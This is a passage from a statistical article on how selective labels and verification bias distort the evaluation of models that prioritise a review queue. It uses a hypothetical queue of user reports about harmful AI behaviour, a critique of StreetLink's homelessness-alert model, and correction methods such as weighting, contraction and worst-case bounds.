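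That percentage is the scan's "sensitivity", which corresponds to recall. The hit rate corresponds to the "positive predictive value", the share of patients with an abnormal scan who have cancer, which is 67% before and after the correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the result of the test under study. If doctors also use other information about the patient, the predictive values can be wrong as well. In the "no unrecorded cue" column above, only recall is distorted, as in the screening example. The transcripts are like a doctor's other information, and they distort the hit rate too.

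*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. It also affects current AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns against applying a predictive value from surgical patients to people having a nodule assessed for the first time. Doctors choose patients for surgery partly because of worrying scans or symptoms, so these patients' nodules may be malignant more often.

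Using a weaker check where an outcome is missing causes a different error. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. The researchers planned X-rays for patients who failed the test and a phone call after seven to ten days for those who passed, and treated both as equally good at detecting fractures. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on those X-rays put the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture below the 97% that doctors wanted. An organisation would make a similar mistake if it counted a low-ranked report as harmless because the user never complained again.

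### Why an equal-capacity comparison cannot show a gain

On past records, a new model's confirmed rate can never be higher than the existing process's hit rate when both lists have the same length. The confirmed rate therefore can't show that the model is better, although it looks like the safe choice for the test because it is a floor, and a floor above the hit rate would mean the model had to be better.

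Suppose the existing process checked k reports in a month and found H of them harmful, and no other source provides outcomes. Any other list of k reports from that month can contain at most those H known harmful reports, so its confirmed rate is at most H ÷ k, which is the existing process's own hit rate. The measured gain is therefore zero at best, and it is zero only if the new list includes all H of those reports.

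This ceiling applies even to a perfect model. In the example, a perfect model would put all 736 harmful reports in its top 1,000 and have a true hit rate of 73.6%, but its confirmed rate would be 34%, the same as the existing process's.

A smaller improvement would look like a failure. Suppose the organisation kept the 800 high-band reports that reviewers chose and replaced their 200 low-band reports with 200 unchecked ones from the high band. The new list would contain 320 + 40 = 360 harmful reports, a gain of two percentage points. Its confirmed rate would be 32%, an apparent loss of two points. The reviewed-only rate would be misleading too, because it would be 40% for both this list and the new model, although this list is better than the existing process and the new model is worse.

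The ceiling does not hold if outcomes also come from elsewhere, such as successful appeals or random review. It also rises when the new list is shorter than the existing one. A list of 500 could contain all 340 known harmful reports, for a confirmed rate of 68%. That would show that the model can sort reports reviewers had already chosen, but the 68% would not be directly comparable with the existing process's 34%, which covers everything the reviewers checked rather than only the model's top 500 reports.

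### StreetLink's 15%

This limit applies to StreetLink because its outreach teams searched for people only after a referral. Wilde and colleagues write that setting k to the number of referrals in each month lets them compare the model's found rate with StreetLink's. If all the recorded finds came from that month's referrals, the model can at best match StreetLink's rate.

Wilde and colleagues recognise a version of this limit for their Referral Model, saying "it is impossible to beat StreetLink's human review process" with labels taken directly from its decisions. They do not extend the point to the Positive Outcome Model, although volunteers' referrals also determined which alerts could have a positive outcome.

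The estimate of over 350 more people in a busy winter month is difficult to test on past data. Outreach teams found 2,323 people in the busiest month of the data. For a test to show 350 more from the same number of referrals, the model's list would have to contain about 2,670 recorded finds.

Yet the published found rate at k = 4,000 is 30.3%, compared with StreetLink's 26.5%. Wilde and colleagues do not explain how this could happen, but two of their tables are enough to work it out. The 2020 preprint and the 2021 journal version contain the same figures and make the same claim.

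Outreach teams found 14,915 people over the 14 test months, or 1,065 a month on average. Even a perfect model, with every one of those people in its top 4,000 each month, would have an average found rate of only 1,065 ÷ 4,000, or 26.6%. The same calculation for other values of k gives these limits:

| k | Highest possible average over all 14 months | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.1% | 31.3% |
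| 3,000 | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| 4,000 | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| 5,000 | 21.3% | 30.6% |
| 7,000 | 15.2% | 27.6% |

From k = 4,000 onwards, the published averages are higher than a perfect model could achieve across all 14 months, so some months must be missing. The falling recall figures already suggested that quiet months drop out. Dividing the average number of people found in the top k by the average recall gives a weighted average of monthly finds in the remaining months, which is about 1,130 at k = 2,000 and 1,790 at k = 4,000. Only one of the 14 months had more than 1,790 finds, so the average at k = 4,000 must come mostly from the busiest months.

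StreetLink made more than 4,000 referrals in six of the 14 months. In those six, it averaged about 6,150 referrals a month, and outreach teams found about 1,630 people a month, or 26.4%. If the model's average covers roughly the same six months, its 30.3% comes from a list about a third shorter than StreetLink's and includes only about 1,210 of the recorded finds a month. Any ranking with some skill will have a higher hit rate on a shorter list.

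The phrase "at least 15%" is justified only if the found rate is a lower bound. It is one for the model's own list of 4,000 alerts, but it doesn't show how the model would do with 6,150.

The two tables are also inconsistent. At k = 6,000, the same division gives about 2,620 finds a month, although the busiest month had only 2,323. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest value it averages, so the test data must have included finds that the monthly table leaves out. Some may be duplicate alerts that received the result of an earlier search. These extra finds make the ceiling slightly less strict, because the model could get credit for finds that StreetLink's rate does not count. Part of the 15% could also come from counting finds in two different ways.

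The 15% does not measure what would happen if StreetLink made the same number of referrals using the model. The true gain could be larger, smaller or negative.

### After the model is deployed

Once an organisation starts using a model, reviewers check all of its top k reports, which reveals its true hit rate. In the 10,000-report example, reviewers would find 280 harmful reports in the first month. Managers might notice the fall from 340, unless the number or mix of reports had changed at the same time.

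Now the reports that only the old process would have chosen have no outcomes. Suppose reviewers also marked the 1,000 reports they would have chosen themselves, and the overlap with the model's list was again 400 reports, 160 of them harmful. The old process would have a confirmed rate of 16%, against 28% for the model. The same ceiling that kept the model from showing a gain would now keep the old process from showing a higher rate than the model, even if the old process were better.

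The model also affects the data used to train its next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "ML model feedback loop" for cases in which a model's training or validation data depends on decisions based on its earlier predictions. In the example, this loop improves the training data on high-band reports. The model cannot see the transcripts, so they no longer influence which of these reports get an outcome, and the next version will learn that about 28% of them are harmful instead of 40%. But reviewers no longer check any low-band reports, so if a new kind of harm appeared in reports with a low text score, the training data would never include it.

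*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case. Put in terms of reports, every report is harmful, but only 10% include a link to the conversation. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to a fixed limit. It gives reports with a link a probability σ(θ) of being harmful and the others σ(−θ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reviewers check every report to which the model gives a probability of at least 50%.

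If the model could learn from all the outcomes, the best permitted value of θ would be 0. Every report would then have a probability of 50%, and reviewers would check them all. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, reviewers check only the reports with a link. All of these turn out to be harmful, so retraining pushes θ to its limit in one step. With a limit of 3, the model would give a probability of 95% to reports with a link and 5% to the others.

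The organisation's records would look excellent because reviewers confirm every report they open, but 90% of the harmful reports would never reach them. The case is artificial because the model has only one number to adjust, so raising the probability for one kind of report lowers it for the other. A model with separate estimates could avoid this error, but it would still get no outcomes for reports without a link.

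Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with data on 100,000 applicants each time. Their own method led to a model closer to the one that full information would have produced than retraining only on the latest accepted applicants did. Adding data from earlier rounds to the latest accepted applicants made almost no difference, so collecting more outcomes does not help much if they all come from the same kind of case.

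A feedback loop can also exaggerate a small real difference. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. A visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. The officer chooses an area at random, in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. If the records start out equal, the next discovery has a 52% chance of being in B, and each discovery in B makes later visits there more likely. The paper proves that the share of visits to B approaches 100%. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the final split of visits depends on chance and on the initial records.

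A review queue can reasonably concentrate on the group with the higher hit rate. But the records make a difference of one percentage point look as if one group had all the hits and the other had none, and almost nobody would notice if A's hit rate later fell below B's.

Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop, because these reports do not depend on where the officer goes. Under the study's formula, A eventually gets 46.4% of visits, close to its 47.6% share of crime, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the records, but 37.6% if reported crimes have only a tenth of the weight of discovered ones.

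StreetLink's model used the number of recent alerts nearby, which depends on the public, and the number of recent referrals and finds nearby, which depends on where StreetLink sent its teams. Wilde and colleagues planned to retrain the model after deployment and expected the model to help fill the gaps in the outcomes. It could do that for promising alerts that volunteers used to pass over, but alerts that it ranked low would still have had no outcome unless volunteers referred them anyway.

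*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that this kind of loop does not arise if cases enter the training data regardless of the decision made about them. Reports drawn for random review meet that condition, because their outcomes enter the data no matter how low the model ranked them.

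## Correcting the estimate from existing records

An organisation that has never used random review must rely on its existing records. Several statistical methods can correct estimates from such records, but each assumes something about how reviewers chose which reports to check. The 10,000-report example is a good test of these methods because we know that 736 of the reports are harmful and that the true hit rate is 28% for the new model and 34% for the existing process.

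### Weighting the reviewed reports

Weighting lets each reviewed report stand in for similar reports that nobody checked. If reviewers checked one in four reports of a certain kind, each of those counts four times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the weight as

w = 1 ÷ P(D = 1 | X)

where P(D = 1 | X) is the chance that a report with recorded features X gets a review. An organisation can estimate this chance by training a model to predict which reports reviewers checked. StreetLink's Referral Model did most of this job, although an alert's outcome also depended on whether the local provider reported back.

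To estimate the hit rate of a list of k reports, an analyst adds up the weights of those that reviewers found harmful and divides by k:

estimated hit rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ D × Y ÷ P(D = 1 | X)

The only recorded feature in the example is the band, so there are two weights:

| Band | Chance of review | Weight | Found harmful | Weighted estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 2.5 | 320 | 800 | 560 |
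| Low | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 40 | 20 | 800 | 176 |
| Total | | | 340 | 1,600 | 736 |

The estimated total is more than twice the true total. Reviewers found 160 harmful reports in the new model's top 1,000. Each has a weight of 2.5, so the estimate is 400 harmful reports, a hit rate of 40%. This equals the reviewed-only hit rate because all 1,000 reports come from one band and have the same weight. The weighted estimate therefore still shows a gain of six percentage points, when the true change is a loss of six.

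The error comes from the transcripts, which influenced what reviewers checked but are not in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that weighting is generally invalid in this situation.

Large weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. Half of the estimated total comes from 20 low-band findings that count 40 times each, so four more findings by chance would have added 160 harmful reports to the estimate. Analysts often cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but gives too little influence to the kinds of report that reviewers rarely check.

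### Reports with no chance of review

Suppose 500 of the low-band reports are in a language that none of the reviewers can read. Their chance of review is zero, so their weight, one divided by that chance, is undefined. Weighting can't account for these reports because the records contain no reviewed report in that language to count more heavily.

Weighting requires every kind of report to have some chance of review, an assumption called positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption rarely holds when experts decide which outcomes become known, because experts always rule out some kinds of case. Rules can have the same effect. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the records may not show how they would have behaved if released.

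One check for this problem is to add up the weights of all the reviewed reports. The total should be roughly the number of reports received, as it is in the example (800 × 2.5 + 200 × 40 = 10,000). If the analyst estimated the chance of review separately for each language, the total would be only 9,500, which would reveal the missing 500. But if the data did not record the language, the total would still be 10,000, because the weights of other low-band reports would also cover the 500, and the check would not reveal the problem.

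An analyst who finds such a gap can limit the estimate to the other 9,500 reports. Any figure for the 500 excluded reports has to come from an assumption or from new reviews.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Imputation replaces each missing outcome with a prediction. The analyst trains a model on the reviewed reports to estimate m(X), the probability that a report with features X is harmful, and uses it wherever there is no finding:

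estimated hit rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ [D × Y + (1 − D) × m(X)]

In the example, m(X) is 40% for the high band and 10% for the low band. The 600 unchecked reports on the new model's list would count as 240 harmful ones. Adding the 160 that reviewers found gives 400, or 40% of the list again. The estimated total is also 1,600 again, because imputation and weighting both assume that checked and unchecked reports in the same band are harmful at the same rate.

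Unlike weighting, imputation can provide estimates for reports that had no chance of review, because a prediction model can produce a number for any report. But for the 500 reports in the unfamiliar language, those estimates would be based entirely on reports in other languages.

Counting every unchecked report as harmless is also imputation, with each missing outcome filled in as zero. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* studies a medical version of this error, in which untested patients count as healthy and doctors test some groups less than others. A model trained on these records can amplify the bias. The paper's remedy uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and refitting the model to those estimates.

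The model under test should not fill in its own missing outcomes. If the new model gave the 600 unchecked reports an average probability of 60%, they would count as 360 harmful reports and its hit rate would come out at 52%, regardless of how many were actually harmful. A more overconfident model would get an even higher hit rate.

### Combining weighting and imputation

A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction for every report, then uses the weighted findings to correct the predictions:

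estimated hit rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ [m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) ÷ P(D = 1 | X)]

With enough data, this estimate is right if either the predictions or the chances of review are right. Suppose an analyst wrongly sets m(X) at 30% for the high band. Using the predictions alone, the analyst would estimate 300 harmful reports in the new model's top 1,000. But reviewers checked 400 of those 1,000 reports and found 160 harmful, 40 more than the 120 predicted. Multiplying the 40 by the weight of 2.5 adds 100 to the estimate, bringing it to 400.

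Now suppose the predictions are right for the checked reports, but the analyst thinks the chance of review is 50% instead of 40%. The 400 checked reports contain the 160 harmful ones predicted, so the correction is zero and the estimated total of harmful reports is again 400.

The true number is 280. The doubly robust method protects against a mistake in estimating one of two quantities from the recorded features, but neither estimate uses the transcripts. An analyst who tried weighting, imputation and the doubly robust method would get 40% each time and might take the agreement as confirmation.

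### Comparing strict and generous reviewers

Contraction, a method introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*, takes advantage of the fact that some decision-makers let more cases through than others. In the original setting of bail, suppose a strict judge releases 70% of defendants and a lenient judge releases 90%. The court assigns defendants to them as if at random, so the two groups are comparable. An analyst who wants to test an algorithm that would release 70% can proceed as follows:

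1. Take the defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's prediction of risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until those left make up 70% of all the defendants this judge saw.
4. Count how many of those left failed to appear in court, and compare their share of all the judge's defendants with the strict judge's figure.

The algorithm only removes people from a group whose outcomes are all known, so the comparison has no missing outcomes.

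Passing a report on for a full check is like releasing a defendant, because both reveal the outcome. Suppose ten first readers each get a random 1,000 of the 10,000 reports and decide which ones to pass on. Nine of them pass on 100 each, of which an average of 34 per reader turn out to be harmful. The tenth passes on 200. The analyst keeps the 100 of these that the new model scores highest and counts how many were harmful.

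Suppose the generous reader's 200 reports were all of her high-band reports, and 56 of them were harmful. The new model orders high-band reports no better than chance, so about 28 of the 100 it keeps would be harmful, six fewer than the other readers found. Contraction therefore correctly estimates a loss of six percentage points, even though nobody recorded which reports had a convincing transcript. It also avoids the ceiling on equal-length comparisons, because the model's list is shorter than the generous reader's and the analyst compares it with other readers' lists.

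The result depends on assigning reports to readers at random. If the generous reader specialised in reports about self-harm, for example, her reports might involve harmful behaviour more often than her colleagues' reports, and the difference would count in the model's favour.

Contraction also cannot test a model at a higher review rate than the most generous reader's, so here it could not test reviewing 30% of reports. In one large set of bail records from New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released about 83% of defendants, so the method could test stricter rules but not one that would release 95%.

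A further problem is that contraction tests the model and the generous reader together. Suppose she had instead passed on 95 of her 100 high-band reports with a convincing transcript, 65 of the 100 without one, and 40 low-band reports. About 31% of the high-band reports on her list would be harmful, so her use of the transcripts would raise the model's apparent hit rate from 28% to 31%.

Finally, 100 reports are too few to distinguish a rate of 28% from one of 34%. By chance alone, a true rate of 28% would often produce a count as low as 23 or as high as 33. The organisation would need several months of records or several generous readers.

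### Extending the pattern to reports nobody passed on

Economists who study bail plot each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the defendants that judge released, then extrapolate to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if judges released every defendant. For a review queue, the same method would estimate the share of all reports that involve harmful behaviour, which is the figure missing from the recall calculation.

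Extrapolating from the first readers' hit rates to every report would be risky. Those who passed on 10% of their reports had a hit rate of 34%, and the reader who passed on all her high-band reports, 20% of her total, had a hit rate of 28%. Extending a straight line through these two points to every report gives an impossible hit rate of −20%. A power curve through the same points gives 18%, but the true rate is 7.4%.

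Extrapolation is more reliable for bail decisions than for report review because lenient judges release most defendants, so the observed pattern has to be extended only slightly. In an overloaded queue, even a reviewer who checks a relatively large share of the reports may leave four-fifths of them unchecked, which would require extrapolating much further.

### Could quiet days do the same job?

Many organisations have no first readers, or do not assign reports to them at random. They could use quiet days in place of the generous reader, because reviewers get further down the queue when fewer reports arrive. If reviewers can check 33 reports a day, they cover 10% of the reports on a normal day with 330 and 20% on a quiet day with 165. The analyst would use the new model to cut the quiet day's reviewed reports to 10% of that day's total, and compare the result with normal days.

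If reviewers ever cleared a day's queue, every report from that day would have an outcome, so the analyst could calculate any model's true hit rate and recall for that day.

The comparison fails if quiet and busy days bring different kinds of report. StreetLink's alerts, for example, surged in bad weather, which also helped predict whether a search would succeed. A surge in reports of harmful AI behaviour might follow a faulty update, in which case more of them would be correct, or a widely shared screenshot, which might bring hundreds of reports of the same incident.

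Reviewers may also check reports more thoroughly on quiet days and so confirm harm that they would have missed on a busy day. If there is a backlog, the reports they check on a quiet day may have arrived during a surge, so the analyst should group reports by the day they arrived.

Changes in staffing are a better basis for comparison than changes in the number of reports. A reviewer's illness is unrelated to what users report that day, as is a public holiday in the reviewers' country if most users live elsewhere. The analyst can check whether the recorded features of reports were similar on the days being compared. A large difference would be a reason to drop the comparison, but similar features would not prove that the unrecorded cues were similar.

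### Learning from agreement at a child-abuse hotline

Another approach uses experts' judgement in place of the missing outcomes. Its main test comes from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which is probably the closest precedent for reviewing AI reports from the public. People call to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which cases a social worker should investigate. The hotline gets about 15,000 calls a year. The county can investigate about 40% of them, and it learns the outcome only for those.

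*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced a risk model. The data included over 800 variables about the families, such as past contact with welfare services, but not what the caller said, which was therefore a large unrecorded cue.

Their method looks for cases in which call workers would almost all make the same decision:

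1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions.
2. Pick out the cases in which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.
3. Check that the prediction does not depend on one or two workers, by estimating how much it would change if each worker's decisions counted slightly more.
4. Use the workers' decision as the label in the cases that pass this check, and the recorded outcome in all others.

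The third step is necessary because only one worker handles each call, and different shifts get different kinds of call. (This would also make it risky to compare quiet and busy days at the hotline.)

The county's model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared a model trained only on this outcome with one trained on their mixed labels. They looked at the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest. The mixed-label model's top quarter included more cases in which the social worker upheld the allegation or the family received services. The two models predicted removals about equally well. The test covered only calls that the county had investigated, so the results are hit rates among reviewed calls only.

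The 2018 paper used a simpler version on the same hotline. It counted a call as negative if the chance of an investigation was below 5%, which supplied labels for cases with no chance of review. This made little difference to the real data because few calls had such a low chance.

In the 10,000-report example, low-band reports had a 2.5% chance of review, so the method would label all 7,800 unreviewed ones harmless and miss the 156 that were harmful. It would add no labels in the high band, where the chance of review was 40%. With weighting used for the high band, the estimated total would be 800 + 20 = 820. This is fairly close to the actual 736 only because counting 240 too many in the high band partly offsets counting 156 too few in the low band. The new model's estimated hit rate would still be 40%.

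De-Arteaga and colleagues explain why the method neither solves nor worsens the problem of unrecorded cues. If workers' decisions depend on something missing from the data, a model cannot predict those decisions with near certainty, so those cases stay out of the group with expert labels.

The hotline also differs from an overloaded queue because someone listened to every call. When nobody opens a report, the lack of a review shows only that reviewers ran out of time. An organisation should therefore apply the method only to reports that someone read and dismissed, and should know why they were dismissed. StreetLink's volunteers, for example, turned down alerts near known hotspots even though a search might well have succeeded.

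### When experts share a bias

Agreement is useful only if the experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with simulations based on vital signs from a real emergency department. They created 20 simulated staff, with various biases against women, who decided which patients needed priority. Outcomes were available only for the patients the staff prioritised.

The results are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

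| Bias among the simulated staff | AUC when trained on outcomes only | AUC when trained on outcomes and expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.779 | 0.796 |
| One of them sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.695 | 0.594 |

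The method still works under the 80% bias because those decisions do not reach the 95% threshold for agreement. The check on individual workers guards against bias from the one who sees almost all the women. When the researchers loosened this check enough to let a single expert determine the label, in a version with no missing outcomes, the AUC fell from about 0.80 to 0.60.

When every expert turns away every woman, the method treats their shared bias as shared knowledge, and the model learns it. The model also learned the bias when no outcomes were missing, and its AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. Past decisions alone are not enough to tell whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a bias.

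De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the expert labels. In the worst of their four cases, the selection rate for women fell by 59 percentage points relative to the rate for men. In the other three, it fell by 10 to 21 points. A large change is a warning sign but does not prove bias, because the outcomes themselves may have understated or overstated one group's needs.

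Reviewers of AI reports could share a similar bias. If they all dismissed complaints about companion chatbots as trivial, the method would record every such complaint as harmless.

### Asking experts to guess

An organisation can also ask experts what they think the missing outcomes would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such guesses for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody can learn whether the doctors were right.

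Of 2,497 patients at one hospital, 1,429 had no usable outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could tell whether they would recover. For each of the 1,429, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

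Shen and colleagues trained a series of models that gave different weights to these guesses. They used the AUC and the Brier score to measure accuracy on the patients with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.25.

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average difference from the experts, missing outcomes |
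|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Some weight on the guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on the guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUCs are almost identical, so testing only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would have shown almost no difference. Yet the model trained on known outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The predictions of the model with heavy weight on the guesses agreed with the experts', but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were worse than predicting 50% for everyone. This may be partly because the two models that used the guesses also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly.

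Nobody can tell which model is most accurate for the 1,429 patients. The experts may have been as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' guesses as evidence of what experts believe rather than as outcomes.

Guesses about AI reports are easier to test, because reviewers can still check most of the reports. In the 10,000-report example, reviewers could spend a minute looking for a convincing transcript in each of the 600 unchecked reports on the new model's list. If the list has the same mix as the rest of the high band, they would find one in 150 reports. If they correctly guessed a 44% chance of harm for those reports and 12% for the other 450, they would expect 66 + 54 = 120 harmful reports. Adding the 160 already found gives the true hit rate of 28%.

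Reviewers could find out how accurate their guesses are by writing one down before each full check and comparing it with the result. But if they also choose which reports to check, their guesses may be less accurate for the reports they skip.

### What a correction can recover

Schubert and colleagues tested weighting directly in a simulation of heart patients. The model saw only a number representing the ECG. In 70% of patients with heart disease, the disease left no trace on the ECG but usually produced another clinical sign. Doctors tested 90% of patients with that sign, and between 5% and 90% of the others depending on the ECG. The researchers trained models on the tested patients and measured how well they ranked the untested ones:

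| Training method | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.378 |
| Weighted by the chance of a test, given the ECG | 0.378 |
| Weighted by the true chance of a test, given the ECG and the clinical sign | 0.638 |
| No weights, with only disease visible on the ECG as the target | 0.638 |

Weighting by the ECG alone made no difference. The model learns the share of tested patients with a given ECG who had the disease, and these weights changed how much those patients counted in training but not that share. Adding the clinical sign to the weights improved the ranking from worse than chance to moderately good.

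The model in the third row scored patients without the clinical sign, which the researchers used only to calculate the weights. An organisation could therefore use a cue to correct its estimates even if it is not available when the model scores new reports.

In the 10,000-report example, reviewers checked 70% of high-band reports with a convincing transcript and 10% of those without. If the new model's list has the same mix as the high band, its 160 harmful findings consist of 154 with a convincing transcript and 6 without. Dividing each count by its review rate gives 154 ÷ 0.7 + 6 ÷ 0.1 = 280, the true number of harmful reports on the list.

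In the fourth row, changing what the model predicts solves the problem. Real patients showed a similar pattern. The study's three main models were trained to predict a procedure to restore blood flow. They had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 for later cardiac events among untested ones. Models trained on heart attacks that tend to show on an ECG, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, reached 0.680 to 0.709 among the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

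For AI reports, the equivalent would be to train a model only on harm that is evident from the recorded text, leaving out harm that reviewers could confirm only from screenshots or logs. The ranking might improve, but the model could not find the kind of harm left out of its training. Its probabilities would also be too low, because they would cover only part of the harm. In the simulation, this approach had a worse Brier score than full weighting (0.214 against 0.183), although the AUCs were equal. The less accurate probabilities would be a drawback for a severity-weighted score, which depends on them.

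The organisation can keep its original target by recording the missing cue, which may still be possible for transcripts. It has the images that users attached, so staff or a language model could mark which of the 10,000 reports contain a convincing transcript, including those that nobody checked. It probably couldn't recover a colleague's remark that a certain reporter is reliable. Schubert and colleagues knew the true chance of a test because they had written the rules for testing, but an organisation that adds transcripts to its weights cannot tell from its records whether reviewers also relied on something else.

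## What can be concluded without assuming the unchecked reports are similar

Weighting and imputation gave the new model a hit rate of 40% because both assume that, within a band, unchecked reports are harmful as often as checked ones. An organisation can drop that assumption if it accepts a range instead of a single figure. It can then narrow the range by adding weaker assumptions one at a time.

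### The lowest and highest possible hit rates

The widest range comes from counting every unchecked report on the model's list first as harmless and then as harmful. With c as the share of the list that reviewers checked and h₁ as the share harmful among those reports,

c × h₁ ≤ true hit rate ≤ c × h₁ + (1 − c)

In the 10,000-report example, reviewers found 160 harmful reports on the new model's list of 1,000 and left 600 unchecked. The list's true hit rate lies between 16%, if none of the unchecked reports are harmful, and 76%, if all of them are. The existing process has a hit rate of 34%, so the gain lies between −18 and +42 percentage points. The width of the range always equals the unchecked share of the list, here 60%. Ten more months of records would not narrow it if reviewers kept choosing reports in the same way.

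These limits are called worst-case bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave it up because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied it to questions of cause and effect and to many other problems.

Worst-case bounds can prove that a proposed list is worse than an existing process of the same capacity, but never that it is better, because the lower bound is the confirmed rate, which cannot exceed the existing hit rate on past records. Suppose reviewers had already checked 800 of the 1,000 reports on a proposed list and found only 100 harmful. Even if the other 200 were all harmful, the list's hit rate would be 30%, below the existing process's 34%.

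An improvement can be established on some other measures. Liu and colleagues count both selecting a negative case and passing over a positive one as errors. If the records show that an existing algorithm does not already strike one of the best balances between accuracy and fairness, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. But an organisation may not want fewer errors if that means finding less harm. In the example, reviewers would make fewer errors if they stopped checking low-band reports, because they would avoid 180 fruitless reviews and miss 20 harmful reports.

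### The range for StreetLink

The figures that Wilde and colleagues published are enough to calculate worst-case bounds for StreetLink's model:

| k | Lowest possible hit rate | Share of alerts with no outcome | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 26% | 85% |
| 500 | 41% | 38% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 42% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 44% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 46% | 76% |

These are approximate because the published figures are averages over months, and the last row mostly describes the busiest ones.

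The bounds even allow the top 50 alerts to be worse than the next 1,950. But this would require searches to succeed far less often for the top alerts without an outcome than for the others without one. For example, if searches failed for all 13 of these top alerts, they would have to succeed for about 64% of the others without an outcome. Such a reversal of the model's ranking is hard to believe, which is a reason to look for assumptions that rule out such extremes.

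StreetLink's hit rate is also known only to within a range. Outreach teams found a person in 26.5% of referrals, but some local providers never reported back. If a quarter of referrals had no outcome, as the project brief suggests, the true rate could be as high as about 51%. The model's range at k = 4,000 starts at 30%, so the two ranges overlap and we cannot tell which list was better.

### Uncertainty that two lists share

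The worst-case range for recall is even wider. In the 10,000-report example, the new model's recall could be anywhere from 2% to 81%, and the existing process's from 4% to 100%. Subtracting the extremes puts the new model's recall anywhere from 98 percentage points below the existing process's to 77 points above it.

That calculation contradicts itself, because it counts the same unchecked reports as harmful for one list and harmless for the other. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, avoid this by calculating the difference directly. Let x be the number of harmful reports among the 600 unchecked ones on the model's list, and y the number among the 8,400 reports on neither list. Then

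model's recall − existing recall = (x − 180) ÷ (340 + x + y)

The difference now lies between −53 and +45 points. Its sign depends only on x, so the organisation can decide which list finds more harm without knowing anything about the other 8,400 reports. The method does not narrow the range for the difference in hit rates, because the existing process's hit rate is already known, which leaves no shared uncertainty to remove.

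Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic version of records for about 48,000 patients whom a health provider had considered for a programme of extra care. They compared doctors' decisions, made with the help of a risk score, with a policy of following the score alone. They assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded cues could have influenced the doctors. When they calculated the difference between the two policies directly, they found that the score alone would do worse on one measure, the share of patients left out who did not need the programme. When they instead calculated a range for each policy and subtracted one from the other, they could not tell whether the score alone would do worse for patients as a whole.

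### Assuming only a direction

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but less believable ones. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

If reviewers choose at least as well as chance, which is a fairly weak assumption, unchecked reports in each band are harmful no more often than checked ones. The new model's hit rate then lies between 16% and 40%, and its gain between −18 and +6 points. The 40% estimate from weighting and imputation is the highest hit rate consistent with this assumption.

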